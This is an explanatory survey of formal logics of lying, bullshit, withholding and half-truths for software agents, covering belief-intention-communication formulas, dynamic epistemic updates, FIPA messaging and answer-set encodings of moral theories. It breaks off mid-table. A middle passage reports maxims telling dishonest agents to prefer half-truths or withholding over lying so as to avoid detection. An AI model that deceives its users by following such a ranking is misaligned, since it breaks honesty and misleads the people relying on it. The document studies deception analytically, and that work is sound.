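**Lying.** The first definition translates the traditional one:

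```
LIE(σ)  =  C_ab σ  ∧  B_a ¬σ  ∧  I_a B_b σ
```

In one formula for lying, the speaker communicates σ, believes that σ is false and intends the hearer to believe σ. The host does this when he says "he isn't here" and hopes the murderer will believe him and leave. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* compared published formulas for lying with the philosophers' conditions, and only this one met them all.

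**Lying about one's own belief.** Now suppose the murderer watched the friend climb in through a window, and the host knows this. The host can't hope to persuade him that the house is empty. He can still say "he isn't here" so that the murderer will think the host knows nothing about it and leave him alone. The intention is now about a higher-order belief:

```
LIEᴮ(σ)  =  C_ab σ  ∧  B_a ¬σ  ∧  I_a B_b B_a σ
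```

The philosopher James Mahon proposed a variant of the definition of lying in which the speaker says something he believes is false and intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it. The variant is meant to cover the case of a crime boss who tells one of his men that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss knows that the man is an informant, so he can't expect to be believed, but he wants the man to think that the boss suspects nothing.

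**Lying with an objective.** The host might instead say "the police are on their way", which he believes to be false, so that the murderer will think it unsafe to stay. Here σ is the statement about the police and φ is "it is unsafe to stay":

```
O-LIE(σ, φ)  =  I_a B_b φ  ∧  ¬B_a B_b φ  ∧  B_a B_b (σ → φ)  ∧  B_a ¬σ  ∧  C_ab σ
```

The host intends the murderer to believe φ and doesn't think the murderer believes it already. He thinks the murderer believes that if σ is true, so is φ. The host believes σ is false, but says it. The formula doesn't require him to intend the murderer to believe σ itself. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes this, as long as he concludes that she can't talk.

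**Bullshit.** BIC can also express the case that a two-valued belief base could not, a host who says "he's in the garden" with no idea where his friend is:

```
BS(σ)  =  C_ab σ  ∧  ¬B_a σ  ∧  ¬B_a ¬σ
```

A bullshitter says σ but believes neither σ nor its negation. He may or may not intend the hearer to believe σ. A salesman on commission who knows nothing about his product still wants customers to believe that it is good. A consultant paid by the hour may want to sound like an expert but not care which advice his client believes.

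**Withholding.** The host could also say nothing about where his friend is:

```
WI(σ)  =  ¬C_ab σ  ∧  B_a σ  ∧  I_a ¬B_b σ
```

The host does not communicate σ, he believes it, and he intends the murderer not to believe it. A host who doesn't know where his friend is fails the second condition, so he is ignorant and is not keeping a secret. A host who knows but doesn't think to mention it fails the third. Whether withholding is wrong depends on whether the hearer was owed the information, and BIC has no operator for obligation.

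**Half-truth.** Finally, the host could say "I saw him at the market an hour ago". He did, and he hopes that the murderer will conclude that the friend is not in the house. With σ for the statement about the market and δ for the false conclusion, the formula is:

```
HT(σ, δ)  =  C_ab σ  ∧  B_a σ  ∧  I_a B_b σ
             ∧  ¬B_a B_b δ  ∧  B_a B_b (σ → δ)
             ∧  B_a ¬δ  ∧  ¬C_ab ¬δ  ∧  I_a B_b δ
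```

The first line is intentional sincere communication. The second means that the host doesn't think the murderer already believes δ, but thinks he believes that if σ is true, so is δ. In the last line, the host believes that δ is false, doesn't correct it and intends the murderer to believe it.

### What follows from the formulas

Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who communicates a statement and intends the hearer to believe it is doing exactly one of three things: communicating sincerely, lying or bullshitting. This holds because the speaker believes the statement, believes its negation or believes neither, and KD45 rules out believing both.

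They also prove that some of the acts include others. Anyone who lies about σ withholds ¬σ, and anyone who tells a half-truth withholds the negation of the false conclusion. One false part makes the whole statement a lie. A job applicant who truthfully claims to type well and falsely claims to write well has lied about the conjunction, but not about the typing.

Bullshit behaves differently, because two claims that are each bullshit can combine into one that isn't. Suppose a host has no idea whether his friend is in the garden or the cellar, but knows he can't be in both. Saying "he's in the garden" would be bullshit, and so would saying "he's in the cellar". Saying he is in both would not be bullshit, because the host believes that is false, and it would be a lie if he intended the murderer to believe it.

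In this logic, an agent that lies, bullshits, withholds or tells a half-truth always believes that it is doing so, because KD45 and the connecting axioms give every agent perfect self-knowledge. This self-knowledge also makes it impossible for agents to bullshit about their own beliefs. For example, "I think he's in the garden" can only be sincere or insincere, because an agent always knows whether it thinks so.

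The rule that speakers communicate every consequence of what they say also has the odd result that every liar communicates something sincerely. If the host lies by saying "he isn't here" at night, he also communicates "he isn't here or it's night", which he believes because he believes that it's night. A program built on BIC would need to distinguish what an agent said from what follows from it.

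### Ranking the forms of dishonesty

Sakama and colleagues rank lying as the worst of the four forms, followed by bullshit, withholding and half-truth. They turn the ranking into maxims for agents that are going to be dishonest anyway:

- Lie, bullshit or withhold as little as possible to achieve your objective.
- Never lie if bullshit would achieve it.
- Never lie or bullshit if withholding would achieve it.
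- Never lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would achieve it.

The reasons for the maxims are partly moral and partly practical. A liar gives the hearer a belief he thinks is false, while a bullshitter doesn't know whether what he says is false. Someone who withholds information says nothing he disbelieves, and someone who tells a half-truth says something he believes. A small lie also distorts the hearer's beliefs less, so it is harder to detect. If everyone followed the maxims, agents could better judge how far to trust one another. An agent caught telling a half-truth might still be trusted not to lie, but one caught lying would presumably also be willing to bullshit, tell half-truths and withhold information.

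The maxim that bullshit is preferable to lying is hard to apply to a single statement, because the speaker's beliefs already determine whether that statement would be bullshit or a lie. A host who knows where his friend is cannot bullshit about the friend's location. To bullshit, he would have to change the subject, for example by claiming that the police are coming when he has no idea whether they are.

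Ranking half-truths above withholding is even harder to accept. In one of the paper's examples, a man tells his girlfriend that he has a permanent job but not that he expects the company to go bankrupt. He wants her to conclude that his income is secure and agree to marry him. If she would also agree without hearing about the job, under the last maxim he should still mention it. Yet mentioning it leaves her with a false belief, whereas silence might only have left her unsure. He also still withholds information from her, as every half-truth does involve withholding. The ranking makes sense as a measure of how far speakers' statements depart from their beliefs, but it is a poor measure of the effect on the hearer. Sakama and colleagues say that they compare dishonest acts only as communication and leave open when such an act is justified.

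### Tweety the penguin

A half-truth misleads because the hearer infers more than the speaker said. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* explains this with an old example from artificial intelligence. If you tell someone that Tweety is a bird but not that Tweety is a penguin, they will probably conclude that Tweety can fly, which is false even though what you said was true. In Caminada's more everyday example, a person who wants a friend to visit truthfully tells him that the newspaper predicts a sunny weekend, but doesn't mention that the newspaper is notoriously unreliable and that the much better television forecast predicts rain.

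The hearer is applying a default rule, which answer set programming expresses with `not`:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
bird(tweety).
```

From these two lines the program concludes that Tweety flies, and adding the fact `penguin(tweety)` removes the conclusion.

Classical logic cannot reproduce this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Whatever follows from "Tweety is a bird" also follows from "Tweety is a bird and a penguin". So if the speaker's full information is true, anything the hearer validly infers from part of it is also true. Caminada writes that withholding can lead a default reasoner to wrong conclusions, whereas it only makes a classical reasoner miss some.

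BIC is built on classical logic, so its formula for half-truths relies on an ordinary conditional. The speaker must think that the hearer already believes σ → δ, in this case "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies". But the speaker thinks that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, and so must regard this conditional as false. The hearer therefore has to be mistaken before the conversation starts. In the cases Caminada describes, the hearer need not be mistaken, because "birds normally fly" is a good rule that one penguin doesn't refute.

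A formula that Sakama and colleagues published in 2010 comes closer. According to the survey of definitions, the speaker in this formula believes that the hearer accepts σ ∧ ¬B_b ¬δ → δ, which means that the hearer infers δ from σ unless the hearer believes δ is false. A hearer who later learns that Tweety can't fly can then drop the conclusion without contradiction. But the speaker must still regard this longer conditional as false, so it only imitates a default rule.

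### Hard cases

The traditional definition and its variants disagree mainly about unusual cases, so these are a good test of the formulas. Another such case comes from a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk because he expects Trofim to distrust him and conclude that he is going to Minsk.

| Case | LIE | LIEᴮ | Classification in BIC |
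|---|---|---|---|
| Ibbieta says that Gris is in the cemetery | yes | yes, if he wants to seem sincere | a lie |
| The crime boss denies that there are informants | no | yes | a lie about his own belief |
| The student denies cheating | no | no | none |
| Mary says that Valentino has been ill | no | no | a half-truth |
| Pavel says that he is going to Pinsk | no | no | sincere communication |

The formula correctly classifies Ibbieta's statement as a lie because it uses belief rather than knowledge. Caminada's short paper defines a lie with K_a ¬p in place of B_a ¬p, which requires the statement to be false, so Ibbieta would not be lying under that definition.

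BIC is less useful for determining whether Ibbieta *deceived* anyone. Sakama and colleagues count a lie as deception only if it succeeds, and they sketch a formula in which the lie causes the hearer to believe σ. By that formula, Ibbieta deceived the soldiers if they believed him. But they ended up with a true belief about where Gris was, and the paper describes deception as causing a *false* belief. The formula therefore needs ¬σ as an extra condition. It also needs an account of how the hearer's beliefs change. BIC lacks one, but dynamic epistemic logic provides it by treating a lie as an operation on a possible-worlds model.

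The student's denial is a bigger problem because BIC cannot distinguish bald-faced lies from jokes, and gives neither a label. The student communicates something he believes to be false without intending the dean to believe it or to think him sincere, and the same description fits a person telling a joke. Dropping the intention condition would make the denial a lie, but also every joke. To separate them, the logic would need a fourth operator for guaranteeing the truth of what one says, and philosophers have not settled what such a guarantee involves.

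Mary's answer fits the half-truth formula well if she expects John to reason that a man with mononucleosis doesn't go on dates. Pavel's answer doesn't fit, because a half-truth requires the speaker to want the hearer to believe the statement, and Pavel wants the opposite. His double bluff meets the definition of sincere communication, so a program that took sincerity in this sense as a sign of honesty would accept it as honest.

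### When a standard requires sincerity

Sakama and colleagues describe dishonest agents so that others can reason about them. The message standard from FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, instead builds sincerity into the meaning of a message. FIPA was an international association of companies and universities that wanted programs from different developers to be able to communicate. Its basic message for passing on a fact is `inform`, here from agent i to agent j:

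```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
   RE:  B_j φ
```

FP, the precondition, requires that the sender i believe φ and not believe that the receiver j already has a view about it. Bif_j φ means that j believes φ or believes its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure but thinks one of them more likely. RE, the "rational effect", is that j comes to believe φ, which is i's reason for sending the message. The standard doesn't guarantee this effect. On receiving the message, j may conclude that i believes φ and wants j to believe it, but whether j then believes φ depends on how far j trusts i.

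An agent violates the standard if it sends `inform` with a statement it disbelieves. An agent that is asked whether something is true may refuse to answer, either because it doesn't know or because it doesn't want the other agent to know, so withholding is possible. According to a footnote, agents might also have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but these cases are outside the standard's scope.

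The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 to defining messages by the sender's beliefs, because nobody outside an agent can check them. If an agent sends `inform` and the statement turns out to be false, other agents can't tell whether it broke the rules or made a mistake. FIPA's own text supports the objection. It allows an agent's goals and intentions to be either explicit data structures or only implicit in the assumptions behind an ordinary program, and it describes testing whether an agent conforms to the formal model as an unsolved problem. Sakama and colleagues quote a related complaint about Arcol, a language its developers had submitted as a candidate for the FIPA standard, according to *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. The complaint is that Arcol also requires sincerity, so it is of no use in commerce or negotiation, where agents can't take sincerity for granted.

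Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent is then answerable for what it asserts, whatever it privately believes, and anyone with a record of the conversation can check whether it contradicts itself or fails to defend its claim. The survey of definitions describes a system of this kind by Elizabeth Sklar and colleagues. Each agent has a public list of its commitments, and asserting p adds p to the list. To assert p honestly, an agent must be able to support it from its own knowledge and the other agent's public commitments. An agent lies when it supports p with invented arguments, although the information it really has supports ¬p.

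Both kinds of assertion change the public list in the same way. They differ only in a precondition about the speaker's private knowledge, so the list can't show which kind was made. The two receptionists who say that the clinic is open would have the same commitment on record, and both would be responsible for the patient's wasted journey. This may be enough for a trading system, where it matters more who pays for an error than why it happened. A program deciding whether either receptionist lied still needs evidence of what each believed.

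## How an announcement or a lie changes what the hearer believes

To judge an utterance by its consequences, a program must work out what the hearer believes afterwards, which BIC cannot do. Dynamic epistemic logic does this by changing the worlds or links in a model of what everyone believes before the utterance. The result is a model of what everyone believes afterwards.

### Deleting worlds and cutting links

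The simplest operation is the truthful public announcement, which Plaza introduced in 1989. Someone makes a true statement that everybody hears and accepts, and the operation deletes every world where the statement is false. In the model of the house, the friend is inside in world w1 and elsewhere in world w2, and the murderer has links from each world to both. If w1 is the actual world, announcing that the friend is in the house deletes w2. The murderer's only remaining link goes from w1 to itself, so he now knows where the friend is.

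A lie cannot be modelled by deleting the worlds where the statement is false, because the actual world is one of them. Announcing "he isn't here" when w1 is the actual world would delete w1. Deleting worlds also cannot give a false belief to agents who start with knowledge. Each world in their model has a link to itself, and that link remains as long as the world does. For a hearer to believe a false statement, the actual world must lose its link to itself.

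In 1997, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed cutting links instead of deleting worlds. After an announcement of φ, the hearers keep only the links that lead to worlds where φ is true. This works whether or not φ is true in the actual world. If it is, the same formulas of the logic hold after cutting links as after deleting worlds.

### What the speaker believes and what the hearer accepts

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* adapts the second method to a speaker who is one of the agents in the model. It defines three kinds of announcement by what the speaker a believes about φ:

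```
truthful:   B_a φ
lie:        B_a ¬φ
bluff:      ¬B_a φ  ∧  ¬B_a ¬φ
```

A bluff has the same belief conditions as bullshit in BIC. None of the definitions includes an intention to deceive. "Truthful" here means sincere, so the receptionist with the old timetable makes a truthful but false announcement, while the one who has read the notice lies.

All three kinds of announcement have the same effect on the links. The speaker's links do not change. A hearer keeps a link only if it leads to a world where the speaker believes φ, so the hearer takes every announcement as sincere.

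Suppose the host says "he isn't here", and both men know that the host knows where his friend is. The host believes the statement only at w2, so the murderer keeps only his links to w2:

| Agent | Links from w1 (friend in the house) | Links from w2 (friend elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| Host, before and after | w1 | w2 |
| Murderer, before | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 |
| Murderer, after | w2 | w2 |

The host has told the truth if w2 is the actual world and lied if w1 is. The murderer's beliefs are the same in both cases, so he can't tell whether the host lied.

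For a bluff, the host must not know where his friend is. With only two worlds, an unsure host has links from each world to both and doesn't believe "he isn't here" at either. The update therefore cuts all the murderer's links. This is because the murderer in that model knows the host is only guessing, so he cannot take him to be sincere. For the bluff to work, the murderer has to think that the host might know, which takes two more worlds:

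| World | Friend | Host's links | Murderer's links before | Murderer's links after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | in the house | w1 | all four | w2 |
| w2 | elsewhere | w2 | all four | w2 |
| w3 | in the house | w3 and w4 | all four | w2 |
| w4 | elsewhere | w3 and w4 | all four | w2 |

The host knows where his friend is in w1 and w2, and is unsure in w3 and w4. Following the links in the last column gives what each man believes after "he isn't here":

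| | Truth (w2) | Lie (w1) | Bluff (w3 or w4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host believes that the friend is | elsewhere | in the house | unsure |
| The murderer believes that the friend is | elsewhere | elsewhere | elsewhere |
| The murderer believes that the host believes this | yes | yes | yes |
| The host believes that the murderer believes the friend is elsewhere | yes | yes | yes |

A program can now check for deception by using the model before the utterance to determine whether the speaker lied, and the model after it to determine whether the hearer has a false belief as a result. In Ibbieta's case, the program would report that he lied but deceived nobody about where Gris was. It would also report that the soldiers falsely believe Ibbieta was sincere.

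The logic also has rules for working out the effect of an utterance without building the second model. For a lie by a to b, they are:

```
[a lies that φ] B_b ψ   ↔   ( B_a ¬φ  →  B_b [a truthfully says φ] ψ )
[a lies that φ] B_a ψ   ↔   ( B_a ¬φ  →  B_a [a lies that φ] ψ )
```

The expression in square brackets means "after this announcement". Under the first rule, the hearer believes ψ after the lie if he already believed that ψ would hold after a *truthful* announcement of φ. Under the second rule, the speaker works out the consequences of the announcement knowing that it is a lie.

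Whether a statement is a lie or a bluff can depend on its wording. A host who is unsure where his friend is bluffs if he says "he isn't here", but lies if he says "I believe he isn't here", because in this account, as in BIC, nobody can bluff about his own beliefs. The difference matters if a program uses Sakama and colleagues' ranking, in which lying is worse than bullshit. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* treats both statements as bluffs. It proves that every statement can be rewritten without the outer "I believe", and it applies the definitions to the rewritten form.

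### Speakers outside the model

*On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues) uses a simpler model in which the speaker is an outside observer whose beliefs are always correct. The definition of a lie can therefore use "φ is false" in place of "the speaker believes that φ is false".

Treating the speaker as an outside observer who knows everything works well for studying what a lie does to its audience, but it is unsuitable for judging speakers, who can be wrong. A program that treated the receptionists this way would call the honest one a liar because the clinic is shut. It would also clear Ibbieta of lying because Gris really was in the cemetery. An outside observer can't bluff either, because bluffing requires being unsure of the truth.

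When the host lies, the update has to leave the speaker's links unchanged. If the lie were represented as an outside observer falsely announcing "the host believes that his friend has gone", the update would cut everyone's links to worlds where the announcement is false. At w1, the host's only link leads to w1 itself, where he believes that his friend is in the house. He would lose that link and end up with contradictory beliefs.

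### Messages that not everyone notices

Everyone in these examples hears the announcement. To model whispers and private messages, Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced event models in the late 1990s. An event model describes what may have happened in the same way that a possible-worlds model describes how things may be. Each event has a precondition, and each agent has links from an event to the events that, as far as the agent can tell, may have taken place. The three kinds of announcement make up one such model:

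| Event | Precondition | Speaker's link leads to | Hearer's link leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful announcement of φ | B_a φ | the same event | the truthful announcement |
| Lie that φ | B_a ¬φ | the same event | the truthful announcement |
| Bluff that φ | neither | the same event | the truthful announcement |

The product update combines an event model with a possible-worlds model in three steps:

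1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. These pairs are the new worlds.
2. Give an agent a link from one pair to another if the agent had a link between the two worlds and also has one between the two events.
3. Keep the facts of the old world in each new pair.

Suppose a neighbour and the murderer are both unsure where the host's friend is. The host texts the neighbour "he's in the house" while the murderer is looking the other way. The two possible events are "message", which has the precondition that the host believes his friend is in the house, and "nothing", which can happen at any world. The host and the neighbour can tell the two events apart. The murderer's links from both lead to "nothing", because it doesn't occur to him that anyone has sent a message.

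There are four possible pairs, but w2 with "message" is ruled out because the host doesn't believe at w2 that his friend is in the house. The remaining three pairs have these links:

| New world | Host | Neighbour | Murderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, message | w1, message | w1, message | w1, nothing; w2, nothing |
| w1, nothing | w1, nothing | w1, nothing; w2, nothing | w1, nothing; w2, nothing |
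| w2, nothing | w2, nothing | w1, nothing; w2, nothing | w1, nothing; w2, nothing |

The actual world is the first row. The neighbour now believes that the friend is in the house. The murderer is still unsure whether the friend is there, and he believes that the neighbour is unsure too, because both of his links lead to worlds where the neighbour is unsure. He now has a false belief about the neighbour, although nobody has lied to him. If he had noticed the neighbour's phone light up, we could give him links from each event to both events, and he would be unsure whether the neighbour knew.

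The new model has three worlds instead of two because w1 now appears both with and without the message. Models can keep growing like this with every message, which matters for planning.

Event models are less good at representing who did something. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* acknowledges that its logic can't distinguish *a* lying to *b* from an event that *a* and *b* perceive differently but that *b* doesn't attribute to *a*. A program that assigns blame would need to add a way to represent who acted, for example with stit logic.

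### When the hearer already believes the opposite

Suppose the murderer watched the friend climb in through a window and knows that the host saw it too. His only link leads to w1. When the host says "he isn't here", the update cuts that link because the host doesn't believe the statement at w1. The murderer then has no links left, so in the model he believes every statement, like the car that was wrongly certain the side road was empty. A real murderer would instead conclude that the host was lying.

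Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that an outside observer's announcement makes the hearer believe everything exactly when the hearer already believes the announcement is false. They see the result as support for Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying destroys people's sense of what is true. This seems too strong, because the result follows from the assumption that hearers accept everything they are told. Arendt also described a different outcome, in which people refuse to believe anything.

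When the speaker is in the model, the hearer's beliefs collapse only if he was already sure that the speaker didn't believe the statement. Suppose the murderer saw the friend climb in but thinks the host may have missed it. One of the murderer's links then leads to a world where the friend is inside and the host wrongly believes that he has gone. Hearing "he isn't here" doesn't remove that link, so the murderer still believes that the friend is inside and concludes that the host is mistaken. A host who lies about his own belief wants the murderer to draw this conclusion.

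**Sceptical hearers.** One remedy is for hearers to reject any announcement that contradicts what they already believe. The event model then includes two versions of each kind of announcement: one that the hearer finds believable, which works as before, and one that he rejects. The speaker may not know which version occurred.

A lie can be informative even when the hearer rejects it, as a riddle in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* shows. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered whole number, zero or higher, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne begins by falsely saying "I know your number," which could be true only if she had 0. Bill thinks she has 2 or 4, so he doesn't believe her. But if she had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and that he would see through the lie either way. With 2, she could hope that he had 1 and would conclude that she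 had 0. The lie therefore gives Bill a reason to think that she has 2.

Sceptical hearers reject corrections as well as lies. For example, a patient who is convinced that the clinic is open won't believe a receptionist who truthfully says that it is shut.

**Plausibility orderings.** Another remedy is to rank the worlds an agent considers possible by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds and knows whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. The agent also ranks events by plausibility. A charitable hearer ranks truth-telling as most plausible, then bluffing, then lying. When the product update combines the two rankings, the event ranking takes priority, and the old ranking of worlds only breaks ties.

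Suppose the murderer thinks that the friend is probably in the house but hasn't ruled out that he is elsewhere. He also thinks that the host knows where the friend is. After the host says "he isn't here", two pairs remain: w1 (the friend is in the house) with a lie, and w2 (the friend is elsewhere) with a truthful announcement. The murderer finds a truthful announcement more plausible than a lie, so he now believes that the friend is elsewhere. He still considers w1 possible, so if he then hears the friend cough upstairs, he can return to his earlier belief without contradiction. If he had *known* from the start that the friend was in the house, only w1 with a lie would remain, and he would know that the host had lied.

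This is closer to how people react, but the murderer gives up any old belief that fell short of knowledge, however strong it was. If the host said "he isn't here", then "he is", then "he isn't" again, a murderer who wasn't sure whether the host knew would change his mind each time. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* acknowledges that its agents believe a lie completely or not at all, and that its models leave out how confidence grows when several people say the same thing.

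*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) lets a hearer hold contradictory information without believing everything. It adds event models to a logic with three truth values, in which a statement can be true, false or both. The bluffing game Coup, where players lie about their cards and others may challenge them to show one, inspired the work. Suppose Cath tells Anne that she has a club and then that she doesn't. In ordinary logic, the first statement removes Anne's links to worlds without the club and the second removes the rest, so she believes everything. In the new logic, Anne can keep a link to a state where "Cath has a club" is both true and false. She then has conflicting information about one card but can still reason about everything else.

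Anne can resolve the conflict by making Cath show the card. The logic represents this as an event that changes the fact itself, though the card in Cath's hand stays the same. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch find their approach more economical than plausibility orderings, and it could suit databases that receive conflicting reports. It is less useful for judging liars because, they note, the logic can no longer distinguish a lie from an error or a random fault in the version where Cath always knows her own card.

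### Hearers who expect lies

Hearers don't always assume that speakers are sincere. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse a simplified form of the game Liar's Dice. Player a bets on heads, and both players stake one euro. Player a then tosses a coin, looks at it in secret and announces heads or tails. If player a announces tails, she loses. If she announces heads, she adds a euro to the stake, and player b must either give up or add a euro and challenge. Player a's best strategy is to announce heads whenever the coin lands heads and a third of the time when it lands tails. Player b should challenge two thirds of the time.

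In their logical model, the announcement doesn't change b's beliefs about the coin, because b considered both heads and tails possible beforehand and still does. They conclude that no real deception takes place, because b expects a to lie sometimes. But they admit that this analysis is too crude. If a follows the best strategy, a announces heads whenever the coin lands heads and a third of the time when it lands tails, so an announcement of heads is true three times out of four. Player b ought to become more confident that the coin landed heads, but the model represents only what b can rule out, not degrees of confidence, so they suggest adding probabilities.

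### Statements about the hearer's ignorance

Some statements become true or false because somebody hears and believes them. Suppose the friend has gone, and the host tells the murderer, "He's gone, and you don't believe it." This is true when the host says it, but the second half becomes false once the murderer believes that the friend has gone. Logicians call such statements Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

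Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, study the opposite case, a false statement that becomes true when somebody announces it. Suppose the friend is in the house, the murderer is unsure whether he is, and the host says, "Either he's gone or you believe he's gone." Both halves are false. The murderer knows he doesn't believe the friend has gone, so he concludes that the first half must be true. He now believes the friend has gone, which makes the second half true, and therefore the whole statement.

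There are four ways in which a statement can be guaranteed to behave when hearers believe it:

| Type | Before the announcement | After the announcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | true | true | "He's gone" |
| Self-refuting | true | false | "He's gone, and you don't believe it" |
| True lie | false | true | "Either he's gone or you believe he's gone" |
| Impossible lie | false | false | "He's gone" |

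"He's gone" appears twice because an announcement doesn't change where the friend is. "You believe he's gone" is also technically a true lie, but only because the murderer knows that it is false. If he accepts it, he loses all his links to possible worlds and so believes everything, including that the friend is gone. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore separate believable true lies from those that work only by making the hearer's beliefs contradictory.

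In BIC, lying requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the statement. Moore sentences such as "He's gone, and you don't believe it" are a problem for this definition. The hearer would have to believe "he's gone, and I don't believe it", which nobody with consistent beliefs and insight into their own mind can do. Agents in BIC never intend the impossible, so the host could never lie by saying this sentence. In dynamic epistemic logic he can, because a lie depends on what he believes when he speaks. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* counts the lie as successful if the hearer comes to believe the factual part, "He's gone".

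In the riddle about the numbers, a lie comes true during the conversation. Anne, who has 2, starts by saying honestly that she doesn't know Bill's number, which rules out her having 0. Bill, who has 3, lies and says that he knows hers. He could only know it if he had 1, so Anne believes him and announces, mistakenly, that she knows his number. Bill then works out that she has 2, because if she had 4 she would have known he was lying. His earlier claim to know her number is now true, but he still lied, so a program has to assess his honesty by what he believed when he spoke.

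A lie can also come true by changing what people do. In another example from Ågotnes and colleagues, two friends are each unsure whether to go to a party. Somebody falsely tells each of them that the other is going, so both decide to go. Modelling this requires events that change facts as well as beliefs.

Repeating a statement can change its truth value again. Ågotnes and colleagues conjectured which sequences of truth values a statement can be guaranteed to follow as someone repeats it. Yamada's *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) disproves the conjecture and gives corrected lists for several logics of knowledge and belief. Successful statements stay true however often people repeat them, but some true lies become false again. With several hearers, some impossible lies, which are still false after the first announcement, become true after a later one. *Eventual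 and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) extends the classification to statements that eventually become true or false when repeated. A program that has to judge a speaker who keeps repeating a statement may therefore need to check the statement's effect more than once.

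## Judging an utterance under rival moral theories

Dynamic epistemic logic can show that the host lied and that the murderer believed him, but not whether the host was right to lie. Judging that requires moral rules that refer to the speaker's beliefs, and moral theories differ on what else the rules should consider. In some theories only the speaker's sincerity matters, while in others the hearer's right to the truth or the consequences matter. Two programs from the same Paris laboratory, written nineteen years apart, each encode several theories and compare their verdicts.

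### Three answers to the murderer

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, used answer set programming (ASP) to model the ethics of lying according to Aristotle, Kant and Constant. In his companion article, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), he notes that a solver can derive each theory's consequences automatically, which helps to compare the theories rigorously. His main example is the murderer at the door, where "I" takes the host's place and can only tell the truth or lie.

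In the Aristotelian program, "I" choose the least unjust action, the one whose worst consequence is no worse than those of the alternatives. Unless the programmer lists an exception, lying and murder are each ranked worse than anything else, and therefore worse than each other. As a result, "I" tell the truth in half of the solver's answer sets and lie in the other half. Adding one line that ranks a lie as better than a murder removes every answer set in which "I" tell the truth. Ganascia notes that the theory has no general principle to justify this line, so the programmer has to state it.

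The Kantian program uses no ranking. "I" may adopt any maxim, or rule of conduct, that everyone could follow. If "I" adopt the maxim of lying, the program assigns it to everyone, and nobody trusts a person whose maxim is to lie. Another rule requires a society in which "I" can trust at least one person. (The printed rule requires someone who is *not* trustworthy, but Ganascia's explanation suggests that the `not` is a mistake.) Lying violates this requirement, so "I" must tell the truth even though the friend dies. This rules out a general right to lie, but the program can still contain individual liars. When Ganascia adds a rule that makes Peter lie whenever the truth would lead to a murder, the only result is that nobody trusts Peter.

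Constant's theory becomes a default with an exception. In simplified notation, with P for the speaker and Q for the questioner, it says:

```
permitted(tell(P,Q,truth)) :- not undeserving(Q).
permitted(tell(P,Q,lie))   :- undeserving(Q).
```

The questioner is undeserving if the worst consequence of telling him the truth is worse than a lie. The solver now returns only the lie, and Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. However, the rule still relies on the default that murder is worse than anything else. By the other default, the lie is also worse than the murder, but the rule never makes that comparison. The programmer therefore determines the verdict by choosing which way to compare them.

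None of the three programs represents belief. The words `truth` and `lie` are labels on the two answers, so the programmer decides which answer is a lie before the program runs.

### One list for the speaker and one for the world

Icard and colleagues' 2026 framework derives this label. Their example is Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's *The Wall* who believes he is misleading the Falangists when he sends them to the cemetery. They add an earlier round of questioning in which he says that Gris is in Madrid, and they call their version a stylised reconstruction of the story.

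Ibbieta's belief base and the environment's, which lists the real facts, differ in two places:

| | Ibbieta's list | The environment's list |
|---|---|---|
| Where Gris is | his family's house | the cemetery |
| Answers the Falangists would find credible | the house, the cemetery, Madrid | the house, the cemetery |

Both lists also say that the Falangists are murderers and are hostile to both men.

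Every message has the form `utter(X, Y, N, force(content))`, where X is the speaker, Y the addressee and N the round of the conversation. The force is `inform` for an assertion and `query` for a question. Causal rules then work out what follows from an utterance. With P for the speaker, Q for the questioner, R for the wanted man and L for a place, the main ones are:

```
check(Q,P,L,R) :- credible(at(R,L),Q), utter(P,Q,N,inform(at(R,L))).
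kill(Q,P,R)    :- at(R,L), check(Q,P,L,R).
escaped(P,Q)   :- evade(P,Q), check(Q,P,madrid,R).
harm(Q,P,uncoveredLie) :- not at(R,L), check(Q,P,L,R), not escaped(P,Q).
```

The Falangists search the place Ibbieta names if they find his answer credible. If Gris is there, they kill him. If he isn't, they harm Ibbieta, unless Ibbieta has escaped during their trip to Madrid. A separate set of rules determines which choices Ibbieta has. When questioned, he must name one place or stay silent, and he can escape only if the Falangists leave for Madrid.

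The program applies the same causal rules to each list. Ibbieta's list gives the consequences he expects, and the environment's list gives the actual ones. Comparing what he says with each list also classifies the utterance:

| | True in the environment's list | False in the environment's list |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

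"Madrid" is an objective lie and "the cemetery" is an erroneous lie. The receptionist who trusted an old timetable told an erroneous truth. The program derives all of these labels, which the 2007 version could not.

### Five tests for a decision

Icard and colleagues encode three theories, two of them in two versions each. Principialism is their name for Constant's view that honesty is a duty with exceptions. In one version, the exception depends on whether the hearer deserves the truth, and in the other it depends on the outcome. Consequentialism also has two versions, one based on expected results and the other on actual results.

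| Theory | A decision is impermissible if | List used |
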